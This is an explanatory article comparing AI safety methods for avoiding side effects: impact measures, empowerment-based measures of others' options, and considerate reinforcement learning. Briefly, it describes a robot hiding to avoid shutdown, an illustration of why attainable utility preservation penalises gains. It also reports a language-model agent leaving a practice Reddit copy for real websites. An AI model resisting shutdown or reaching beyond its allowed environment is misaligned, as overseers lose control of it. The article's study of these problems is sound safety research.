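# Preserving other agents' options: considerate and empowerment-based AI compared with respect for boundaries

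## What problem do these methods try to solve?

An AI can carry out its task exactly as written and still do damage, because the task description omits most of what people want left unchanged. AI safety researchers call such damage a side effect, meaning a change the AI makes to the world that its task did not call for. To prevent side effects, some methods score each action by how it affects the future options of other agents. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a robot or a program.

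Suppose a robot uses a workshop's only key to let itself in, builds a box, then locks up and takes the key with it. It has done its job, but the next worker finds the door locked and goes home.

The robot's objective is incomplete because its instructions covered the box but not the key. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an objective about one part of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest. An AI with such an objective may cause a major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on its task. In the workshop, that gain is the moment the robot saves by not hanging up the key. A designer could add a rule about keys, but a robot might also ruin vases, electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every such object.

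*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) tests the one-key case in a gridworld, a simulated floor of squares on which programs move one step at a time. Two programs each had to fetch wood, a hammer and the only key, make a box in a locked factory and leave. Each lost a point per step. When the first program learned with no weight on the second one's reward, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second was stranded and scored −123. Returning the key on the way out lowered the first program's score by one point, to −25, and raised the second's by 90, to −33.

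Economists call a harm that falls on someone outside the decision a negative externality. Amodei and colleagues thought that externalities were the real concern and that side effects were a stand-in for them: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." If the robot had swept the floor on its way out, that would have been a side effect, but nobody would have objected. Judging whether a change hurts somebody therefore requires knowing something about the people it affects, not just how large the change is.

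### A few terms from reinforcement learning

Most of the methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is standing, where the key is, and whether the box exists yet. An action is a single move, such as stepping left or picking up the key. The reward is the number the robot receives after each action, here minus one per step, so extra steps lower its total. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as heading for the exit when the box is finished.

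Discounting makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a point that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35. The value function gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there onwards if it follows a policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right]$$

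A state's attainable value for an agent is its value under the best policy open to that agent. It depends on the agent's goal and abilities. For example, the state "door locked, key in the robot's hand" is good for a robot that has another box to build, but terrible for a worker who has the same box to build.

### Three older measures of lost possibilities

The simplest remedy is to penalise the AI for any difference between the current state of the world and its starting state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such an AI would resist every change, including changes other people make. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the AI had stayed passive avoids this problem, although "passive" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Researchers call the point of comparison a baseline and the whole score an impact measure. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers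 introduced three impact measures based on what could still happen in the world, rather than just its current state.

Relative reachability came first. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the trip takes under the best policy. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks as the trip gets longer, and is 0 if no route exists. The penalty is the average shortfall against the baseline, over all states:

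$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here s_t is the actual state and s′_t is the baseline state. At each step the robot receives its task reward minus β times this penalty, where β sets how much lost possibilities count. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact, and a robot that breaks a hundred vases loses access to far more states. This improves on an older test, which checked whether the robot could get back to the baseline state and gave the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. The robot can still break eggs to make an omelette if the task reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

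Much of the difficulty lay in choosing the baseline against which a robot's effects are measured. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a loss, so the robot takes the dish off the belt before the customer gets it. If the baseline is a world in which the robot did nothing, the sushi disappears anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But this second baseline fails when the task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A third baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step, which removes the reason to put the vase back. The same group later found a case where this fails too. A robot opens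 the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase unless the robot shuts the door again. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the robot has no incentive to shut the door.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave the AI a set of extra reward functions R₁ to R_N and penalised any action that changed how well it could pursue them:

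$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Q_i(s, a) is the AI's attainable value under goal i if it takes action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The method rescales the sum and subtracts it from the task reward. It penalizes gains as well as losses, which matters when, for example, a robot is about to be shut down. Hiding in the factory would give the robot a higher attainable value than being switched off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

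Surprisingly, the extra goals could be random. Five were enough to avoid the side effect in a gridworld where taking the shortest path gets a crate stuck in a corner. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that very different goals tend to rely on the same means. For example, expensive factory equipment can make many kinds of widget, so wrecking it sets back many goals at once, probably including the one the designers should have specified. A single random goal was enough in the much larger simulated worlds of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to restrain a stronger AI, replacing the attainable values with scores from a panel of weaker overseers.

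The third measure comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), which argues that side effects matter because somebody may want something else done in the same place afterwards. The AI gets a bonus in proportion to how well it could do a new task after its present one, with every possible goal state equally likely. With that bonus alone, the robot took the sushi in every episode. The paper corrects this by comparing the robot with an imaginary companion that has done nothing so far. The robot gets credit for a future task only if the companion could complete it too, and no sooner than the companion could. When the corrected bonus was computed exactly, the robot left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the vase world, the crate world or a puzzle with two boxes and two coins. On a three-box puzzle the exact computation ran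 out of memory, and an approximation averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three with no bonus. In worlds without chance events, the corrected bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna called the three methods "different variations of the same idea", which is that the agent preserves its own future options. She also doubted that an impact measure could be useful without containing any information about human preferences. Her example, borrowed from Stuart Armstrong, was a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody cares about this unless the water is special, in which case somebody may care a great deal.

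### The robot can get in and the next worker cannot

These measures leave out both preferences and the next worker. In all three formulas, the "best policy" is the best policy for the AI, given its body, keys and permissions.

In the workshop example, taking the key reduces the next worker's chance of building a box from good to zero, but barely changes which states the robot can reach. Suppose the robot stands at the gate, ten steps from the hook where the key belongs, with a discount factor of 0.99. Consider the state in which the key hangs on the hook with the robot beside it. If the robot left the key behind, that state is ten steps away and its reachability is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. If the robot has the key, it needs one more step to hang it up, so the reachability is about 0.895. States in which the robot is back at the workbench are, if anything, nearer with the key in hand. Even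 a state in which the next worker has finished a box remains reachable, because the robot *could* walk back and hand over the key.

This calculation assumes that the robot still holds the key when its next task begins. If the designers instead have it plan for a next task that starts at the door with empty hands, the robot will need the key to be on the hook, just as anyone else would, so it will put the key back. The older methods therefore do protect other people by accident, to the extent that other people resemble the robot.

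In the conference version of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an agent plans for others as though they were itself, but their abilities or needs differ. They put a simplified future-tasks agent, without the idle companion, in a shared kitchen and had it plan as though it would be the next cook. When the next cook had the same abilities, the agent closed the fridge and the ingredients stayed usable. In another test, a tall agent returned the salt to the top shelf, so the short cook who came next needed an extra step. In a third, cooking contaminated the kitchen and the next cook had an allergy. The agent cleaned for one step, which would have been enough for itself, but the next cook needed a disinfected kitchen, which takes two steps, and could not cook at all.

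Permissions can limit an agent's options just as height or allergies can. Another layout has a locked mail room, one key, and three places to leave it. The acting agent can enter every room, but only two of the five agents who may come later can enter the nearest room where the key may hang. If the acting agent leaves the key there, it can still get the key back, but three of the later agents can't reach it.

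In a separate episode, the host of AXRP (2021) asked Turner why a designer would measure the robot's abilities, since a broken vase seems to be a loss to its owner more than to the robot. Turner replied that a designer knows which actions a robot can take, whereas a person's possible actions are hard to write down. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, then there is a limit to how badly things can turn out for them, provided that what the robot can achieve tracks what they can achieve. He granted that it does not always do so. The argument also requires somebody to notice the missing key and order the robot back, and the worker at the locked door may have no authority over the robot.

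The obvious fix is to measure other agents' abilities directly. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines negative side effects by how they affect the agency of others in the same environment. Considerate reinforcement learning adds other agents' expected reward to the AI's own. Other methods use empowerment, which is roughly the amount of control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. These methods differ a good deal in their mathematics, but they all propose that an AI should keep other agents' options open.

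A separate proposal focuses on other agents' boundaries instead of their future options, and says that an AI should not cross them. A boundary is, roughly, whatever separates an agent's inside from its surroundings, as skin does for a body. The robot that leaves with the key has clearly failed to preserve the worker's options. But it never touched the worker, so whether it crossed the worker's boundary depends on where that boundary lies.

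## How can another agent's options be measured?

If an AI is to keep a person's options open, its designers need a number for how open they are. That number should reflect how much control she has over where she ends up, which the obvious method, counting the possible outcomes, can miss. Suppose she is in a room with four exits, each leading to a different room, and has to leave through one of them. She has four options, or two if somebody locks two of the exits. Now suppose all four doors are open, but a third party carries her to one of the four rooms at random, whichever door she heads for. There are still four places where she might end up, but she no longer has any control over which one it is.

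Researchers have proposed several measures that agree on the first two cases but disagree on the third. Nearly all come from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. If p(s) is the probability that the person ends up in room s, then

$$H(S)=-\sum_{s}p(s)\log_2 p(s)$$

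Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If she is equally likely to end up in any of the four rooms, the entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find her. If she takes the north door seven times in ten and each of the others one time in ten, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits, because guessing "north" is usually right.

Conditional entropy, written H(S|A), is the uncertainty about the room that remains once somebody knows which door she chose. Mutual information is the amount by which that knowledge reduced the uncertainty:

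$$I(A;S)=H(S)-H(S\mid A)$$

When she freely picks among four open doors, each with equal probability, there are 2 bits of uncertainty about which room she will end up in. Knowing her choice removes all of it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. When the third party carries her off, the uncertainty is still 2 bits after her choice is known, because her choice doesn't affect which room she ends up in, so the mutual information is 0.

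Mutual information also depends on how often she uses each door. If she always leaves by the north door, there is nothing to be uncertain about, so the mutual information is 0 even though the other three doors are open. Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit by taking the largest mutual information that any pattern of choices could produce:

$$C=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

In communications engineering, capacity is the highest rate at which a noisy line can carry messages reliably. Here the building corresponds to the line, her choice of door is the input, and the room she reaches is the output.

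### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what its sensors later register:

$$\mathfrak{E}_t=\max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n;S_{t+n})$$

A_t^n is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and S_{t+n} is the state of the sensors n steps later. The number n is the horizon. The group wanted one measure that would cover sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and a bank balance for a person, since each gives its owner more possibilities. They also had a precedent in Othello, where play improved when people noticed that "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, was worth having for its own sake.

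With a horizon of one step, the person in the room has 2 bits of empowerment when all four exits are open, 1 bit when two are locked, and 0 bits when the third party moves her at random.

*Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that in a world without chance events, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Its example is a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences. On an open floor, those sequences end in only 61 different squares, because many of them lead to the same place, as left-then-right and right-then-left do. The agent's empowerment is therefore log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits.

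The person need not follow the pattern of choices that achieves the maximum. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use that pattern only to score a state, not to predict what anyone will do.

Other agents do affect the score, because they are part of the channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average over the robot's actions according to its policy, so a person's empowerment depends on what the robot is going to do. Interference can remove most of her empowerment even if she still usually gets where she wants to go. Suppose a robot tosses a coin each time to decide whether to let her go to the room she chose or carry her to a random room. She still reaches the room she chose five times in eight, but her empowerment drops from 2 bits to about 0.45.

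A person's measured options also depend on whether she can look before she acts. Klyubin and colleagues defined an open-loop version, in which the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and they count the whole series of states instead of only the last. Suppose a caretaker is about to shuffle which door leads to which room and will then post the new plan on the wall. If the person has to choose a door before the shuffle, and the final state records only her room, her empowerment is 0 bits. If she can read the plan first, it is 2 bits. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios and require far more computation, but in this example all of her empowerment depends on it.

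### What she could do and what she tends to do

An AI that watches a person sees only what she actually does. For this reason Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, dropped the maximum and measured the mutual information under the policies that the human and the robot really follow. They called the result effective empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t^H;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

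Here a_t^H is the human's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. Smaller numbers of steps are more likely, and the average is about ten when γ = 0.9. The sum includes her influence over the whole episode, so an assistant has a reason to act now in ways that will give her influence later.

For the same actions and outcomes, effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual behaviour generates, can never exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all patterns of behaviour, including the actual one. The gap can be large. The person who favours the north door has an effective empowerment of 1.36 bits in a single step and an empowerment of 2 bits. If she always leaves by the north door, her effective empowerment is 0, while her empowerment is still 2 bits. An assistant could then lock the other three doors without lowering her effective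 empowerment, although her empowerment would fall to 0. Similarly, locking a fire exit that nobody has yet needed would leave effective empowerment unchanged.

Myers and colleagues regard the dependence on behaviour as an advantage because it directs help towards the states that people want to reach, rather than towards every state. That seems right for an assistant deciding which options to help someone reach, but it is a poor fit for deciding which options the assistant may take away.

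Papers sometimes confuse the two quantities. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines effective empowerment under everybody's actual policies and states that Du and colleagues used the same quantity. This is wrong as far as the definition goes. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) defines empowerment as the maximum, and specifies that the distribution over action sequences is used only for the calculation and never generates behaviour. Myers and colleagues also list Du and colleagues among those who measured the highest possible influence. In their experiments, however, Du and colleagues computed neither quantity. They counted end states in one experiment and computed a variance in the other.

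### Three measures of choice

To compute a person's empowerment, an AI needs a list of her possible actions, a simulator to try them in, and a way to search over every pattern of choices. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) proposed three simpler measures meant to require only observation of the agent being helped. They call this agent the leader and its policy π_L.

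Discrete choice is the number of states in which the leader has any chance of being after n steps:

$$DC^n_L(s_t)=\big|\operatorname{range}(S_{t+n}\mid s_t)\big|$$

Entropic choice is the entropy of that future state, so that a room she hardly ever reaches counts for less than one she often reaches. It can never exceed the logarithm of the discrete choice:

$$EC^n_L(s_t)=H(S_{t+n}\mid s_t)$$

Immediate choice looks only one step ahead and assumes that different actions always lead to different states. Under that assumption the entropy of the next state equals the entropy of the leader's next action, and the helper can ignore the rest of the world:

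$$IC_L(s_t)=H\big(\pi_L(a\mid s_t)\big)$$

A complication arises once the helper is in the building too, because the state then includes the helper's own position. Suppose the person is locked in a cell while the helper wanders at random among four corners of the corridor. The entropy of the whole state is 2 bits, all of it due to the helper. A helper rewarded for entropy could raise its score by wandering more. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition on the helper's actions A_A over the same period:

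$$EC^n_L(s_t)=H\big(S_{t+n}\mid A_A^{t:t+n-1},\pi_L,s_t\big)$$

Conditional on the helper's movements, the prisoner's entropic choice is 0, as it should be. This correction also works when the helper carries the person off to a random room, because the helper's action determines where she ends up. It doesn't help when someone else or the wind carries her off. Her future then varies for reasons unrelated to the helper, so her entropic choice is still 2 bits.

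Franzmeyer and colleagues also worked out how entropic choice relates to empowerment. If the distribution over actions in the empowerment formula is the leader's own policy, then the formula gives

$$I(A;S\mid s_t)=EC^n_L(s_t)-H(S_{t+n}\mid A,s_t)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once her actions are known. In a deterministic world it is zero, so the two measures are equal. The researchers describe this as equality with empowerment, but strictly the equality is with effective empowerment, which uses her policy in place of the maximum. It holds for empowerment proper only if her policy happens to achieve that maximum.

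The table applies all five measures to the room with four exits, one step ahead. Discrete choice is a count, and the other figures are in bits. In the last row she still tries each door equally often.

| Situation | Discrete choice | Entropic choice | Immediate choice | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four exits open, each equally likely | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two exits locked, the others equally likely | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
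| Four exits open, north door 70% of the time | 4 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2 |
| Four exits open, always the north door | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A third party moves her at random | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only empowerment gives the intuitive answer in every row. It is also the hardest of the five to compute.

### Calculating the maximum in small worlds

When there are few actions and states, and the probability that each action leads to each state is known, the standard way to compute empowerment is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which two engineers published independently in 1972. It starts by treating every action as equally likely, then repeatedly shifts weight towards the actions whose results differ most from the average.

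Suppose the north and south doors work normally, but the east and west doors both open onto a revolving platform that delivers her to the east or west room with equal chance. For each action a, the algorithm computes how far its results differ from the overall mix:

$$d(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{p(s)}$$

With all four doors equally likely, every room has probability 1/4, so d is 2 for north and south and 1 for east and west. The average is 1.5 bits. The algorithm then multiplies the probability of each action by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. North and south rise to 1/3 each, and east and west fall to 1/6 each. When it computes d again, all four values are log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. No other choice of probabilities gives a higher average, so her empowerment is log₂ 3 bits. This is correct because she can bring about three distinguishable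 results, which are reaching the north room, reaching the south room, and reaching one of the east and west rooms.

In most cases the method takes many rounds, and it needs the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, so Du and colleagues rule the method out for long horizons or large sets of states and actions.

### Counting end states and measuring their spread

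Du and colleagues used a method that takes less computation in their gridworld, where an assistant moves heavy blocks out of a simulated person's way. They sampled 1,000 trajectories, counted the distinct final arrangements of person and blocks, and took the logarithm. The assistant needed a simulator and the rule that the person can step into any free neighbouring square, but it did not need her policy or goal.

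Counting works when nothing happens by chance and the sample is big enough to include the rare end states. With chance events, it has the same fault as discrete choice, so the person whom a third party moves at random scores 2 bits. Including the blocks in the count is another problem. Franzmeyer and colleagues, who ran this method as a comparison, suspected that its results were erratic because the score included the helper's own empowerment.

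Counting end states is meaningless when positions vary continuously, because no two are ever quite the same. For a video game in which people land a spacecraft, Du and colleagues replaced the count with the variance of the craft's final position over ten random trajectories. They state that this assumes noise that is the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. Even without noise, variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose the four exits lead to rooms along a corridor, 1 metre and 3 metres away on each side. If all four are equally likely, the variance is 5 square metres. Locking the two nearer rooms raises it to 9 but reduces her empowerment from 2 bits to 1, so an assistant rewarded for variance would have a reason to lock them.

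In continuous systems where the effects of actions add up linearly and the noise is Gaussian, a procedure called water-filling finds the exact capacity. It divides a fixed amount of effort among the independent directions in which an agent can push the system, favouring those where the response stands out most from the noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this method and adds observation noise because a perfectly precise measurement of a continuous quantity could carry unlimited information.

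Yang and colleagues' estimator differs from their own definition. For each of the person's possible first actions, it runs many three-step simulations in which every other move, including the assistant's, is uniformly random. It then computes the mutual information between the first action and the grid square where she ends up. This requires a simulator and a list of her possible actions. Her actual policy doesn't affect the score, and the assistant's policy affects it only through the situations it has already brought about. Her possessions affect the score only if they change where she can be three steps later. In the workshop from the previous section, a key in the next worker's hand would add nothing to her score if the door were four steps away.

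### Learning the measure from observation

Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper starts without a simulator. It estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each state follows each other state, keeping separate counts for each of its own positions. Raising the matrix of these probabilities to the nth power gives the probability that the leader will be in each state n steps later. The number of non-zero probabilities is the discrete choice, and their entropy is the entropic choice. The calculation assumes that the helper will stay where it is for all n steps.

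This is practical only for small worlds. In larger ones, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice, which requires a helper to estimate how varied the leader's next action is. In principle, the helper can learn this by watching the leader. In their two larger experiments, however, they read the figure directly from the leader's trained network to test the objective separately from the estimator. Those experiments therefore do not show how well a helper could do by observation alone.

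Myers and colleagues train neural networks to pick out the future that followed a given situation from among futures taken from other moments. One network receives the person's action as an input and another does not. If the first network does much better, her action carried information about what came next, and the difference between the two scores estimates the mutual information. The method doesn't need a simulator, a list of actions or a guess at her goal. It does need a record of what she did at each step, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge could be hard to obtain.

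Estimates made from records can also mistake correlation for control. Salge and colleagues define empowerment by what would follow if somebody set the agent's action from outside, but records contain only which actions and outcomes occurred together. Suppose the third party announces each morning which room it will carry the person to, and she walks to the matching door. Her choice of door then predicts the room perfectly, so the records show 2 bits of mutual information even though she has no control. The estimate is correct only if the description of the state includes the announcement.

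Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapted the learned method to AI agents that act by reading and writing text. Different words can describe the same state, but a method that counts strings treats "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as two states. Their program, EELMA, therefore first converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.

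EELMA was tested on a small gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where effective empowerment could also be computed directly. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly computed values was between 0.80 and 0.94. When the gridworld descriptions were paraphrased, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA. The agents' effective empowerment was also compared with the maximum possible, computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It fell further below that maximum as boxes were added to the grid or disks to the puzzle, so the agents were using less of the control available to them.

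In a customer-service test, the less capable models made more varied tool calls. The entropy of the states that agents visited therefore ranked the models roughly backwards, with a correlation of −0.71 with reward, compared with +0.71 for estimated empowerment. As in the first and last rows of the table, but now in a realistic setting, varied outcomes were not evidence of control. The estimator, EELMA, also made errors. On the retail tasks, where every model did badly, small models invented invalid tool calls that produced varied error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as influence. Some estimates were also negative because of the approximation, although true mutual information cannot be negative.

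### How the horizon and the description of the state change the answer

Suppose three of the four exits lead to closets whose doors lock behind her, and the fourth leads to a street with a hundred shops. Measured one step ahead, locking any exit reduces her options by 0.42 bits. In two steps, she can reach three closets or a hundred shops, for a total of 6.69 bits. Locking the exit to a closet then reduces that total by about 0.01 bits, while locking the street door reduces it by 5.1. An assistant that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to lock a closet rather than the street door.

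A longer horizon isn't always better. In a small building where every room connects to every other, a person with enough time can get anywhere from anywhere, so her empowerment is the same wherever she stands. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested Du and colleagues' method in a gridworld with a door that only the helper could hold open. The helper opened it at horizons of two to five steps, but not at any other horizon they tried, up to twelve.

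The description of the state matters at least as much. Klyubin and colleagues asked whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if the state records only which page is showing. Adding the feeling in each hand to the state gives them different results and raises the reader's empowerment. In the room with four exits, the figures of 2 bits and 1 bit depend on the rule that she has to leave. If staying put also counts as an outcome, she has log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits with four exits open and log₂ 3 = 1.58 with two locked, so the locks reduce her empowerment by 0.74 bits instead of 1. If the state also records which foot she puts forward first, she has one more bit in every case.

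Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if she never perceives any result. On this definition, a person who cannot tell the four rooms apart has 0 bits of empowerment even with every door open. Song and colleagues instead define the measure over the true state of the world, which would give her 2 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* lets the designer choose which parts of the future state count.

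Whoever makes that decision also decides which kinds of control are worth having. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, a model working on a practice copy of Reddit left the copy for real websites in 40% of its attempts. It failed the tasks, but its estimated empowerment was high because the outside pages counted as states like any others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an interface can offer a person any amount of empowerment over details that matter to none of her possible goals. They compare empowerment with individual power, a measure that starts from a list of those goals and scores how reliably she could attain each one.

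## How does considerate reinforcement learning protect others' wellbeing?

Under Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' considerate reinforcement learning, a robot returns the workshop key because it loses points if the next worker can't get in. Unlike empowerment, which depends on how much a person can control, this method depends on how well she can expect to do, so its designers have to know something about what she wants.

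### The reward for leaving things in good order

In the basic version, the AI acts alone until it reaches a terminal state, one that ends its task, such as having left the workshop. The other agents then act, each following a fixed policy. The designers give the AI a finite set of value functions and a probability P(V) for each. Two value functions may represent two people or two guesses about what one person wants, so the AI doesn't need to know how many people will come after it.

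The AI gets its ordinary reward r₁ at every step. On the step that takes it into a terminal state s′, it also gets a bonus or penalty for the condition in which it leaves the world:

$$r(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\ \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,F(s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal}\end{cases}$$

The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. If α₂ is 0, the AI ignores everyone else, and if α₁ is 0, it ignores its own task reward. A negative α₂ would reward the AI for leaving people worse off, a misuse that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026), which models how people and machines share space, also represents consideration as a single number, and a negative value produces the opposite of considerate behaviour.

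F(s′) condenses the value functions into a single figure. It has three versions:

$$F_{\text{average}}(s')=\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

$$F_{\text{worst case}}(s')=\min_{V:\,P(V)>0}V(s')$$

$$F_{\text{no negative change}}(s')=\sum_{V}P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

Here s₀ is the AI's starting state. If nothing is discounted and every V is the AI's own value function for some possible later task, the average version is the same as the simple future-task bonus from the first section.

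Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared the versions in a gridworld where six agents come in one at a time, each through its own door, to play with a doll. Agents lose a point for every step. The AI goes first, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10. With no bonus, it walks away with the doll. If it plans as though all the later players were itself, it leaves the doll at its own door. Under the average version, it puts the doll as close as possible to most of the players, and under the worst-case version, it shortens the trip for whoever is farthest away. Under the no-negative-change version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.

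The cap in the last formula explains that result. If the AI moved the doll two steps nearer to four players and two steps farther from another, the average would go up. But the formula caps each player's value at its starting level, so it includes the full loss and none of the gains.

Because the cap applies to each value function separately, a benefit to one player can't make up for harm to another. Harm and benefit to the same person can still cancel out. A robot that breaks a woman's vase and then does enough of her housework to restore her expected reward is not penalized. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that the best policy may do just enough good to balance the harm. The method also lets designers merge several people into one value function, and then one person's gain can offset another's loss.

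To tell people apart, the designers can give each agent i its own caring coefficient α_i and its own set of possible value functions. The bonus is then either a weighted sum over agents or the figure for whichever agent is worst off:

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_i\; \alpha_i\sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V^{(i)}_j(s')$$

The worst-off and worst-case versions can give very different answers. For example, two cooks will use a kitchen after the AI. The first is certain to score −10. The second has a 1% chance of having an allergy and scoring −100, and otherwise will score −5. The worst-case version uses −100, however unlikely the allergy is. The worst-off version first averages each cook's possible scores, weighted by their probability. This gives −10 and −5.95, so it uses the first cook's −10.

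The coefficients in the worst-off formula can also have the opposite of their intended effect. When people expect losses, a larger coefficient makes a person's figure more negative and so more likely to be the one that counts. When people expect gains, a larger coefficient raises the figure and makes it less likely to count. For example, if two people expect 4 and 6, the person with 4 determines the bonus. Doubling her coefficient raises her figure to 8, and the bonus then depends only on the other person.

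### Two thresholds in the workshop

The workshop scores in the first section came from a version for agents who act at the same time. In that version the AI gets a share of the others' reward at every step instead of a lump sum at the end:

$$r_{\text{sim}}(s,a,s')=\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s')+\sum_{i\geq 2}\alpha_i\sum_j P(r_{ij})\;r^{(i)}_j(s,a,s')$$

This requires guessing other agents' reward functions, r_j^(i), rather than their value functions. The second worker in the experiment followed a script. It fetched the key, the hammer and the wood, in that order of priority, made its box, and hung the key on a hook near the exit. If the key was gone, it collected the hammer and the wood and waited by the hook.

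With α₁ fixed at 1, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found three patterns of behaviour as α₂ increased:

| Caring coefficient α₂ | What the AI does | AI's score | Second worker's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second worker use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

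The thresholds follow from the scores. The AI maximises its own score plus α₂ times the other worker's, so it returns the key when

$$-25-33\alpha_2>-24-123\alpha_2,\quad\text{that is, when }\alpha_2>\tfrac{1}{90}\approx 0.011$$

Returning the key costs the AI 1 point and saves the other worker 90. Waiting for the other worker to finish costs the AI 8 points and saves the other worker 8, so the AI waits only when

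$$-33-25\alpha_2>-25-33\alpha_2,\quad\text{that is, when }\alpha_2>1$$

The caring coefficient is the most points the AI will give up to save someone else one point.

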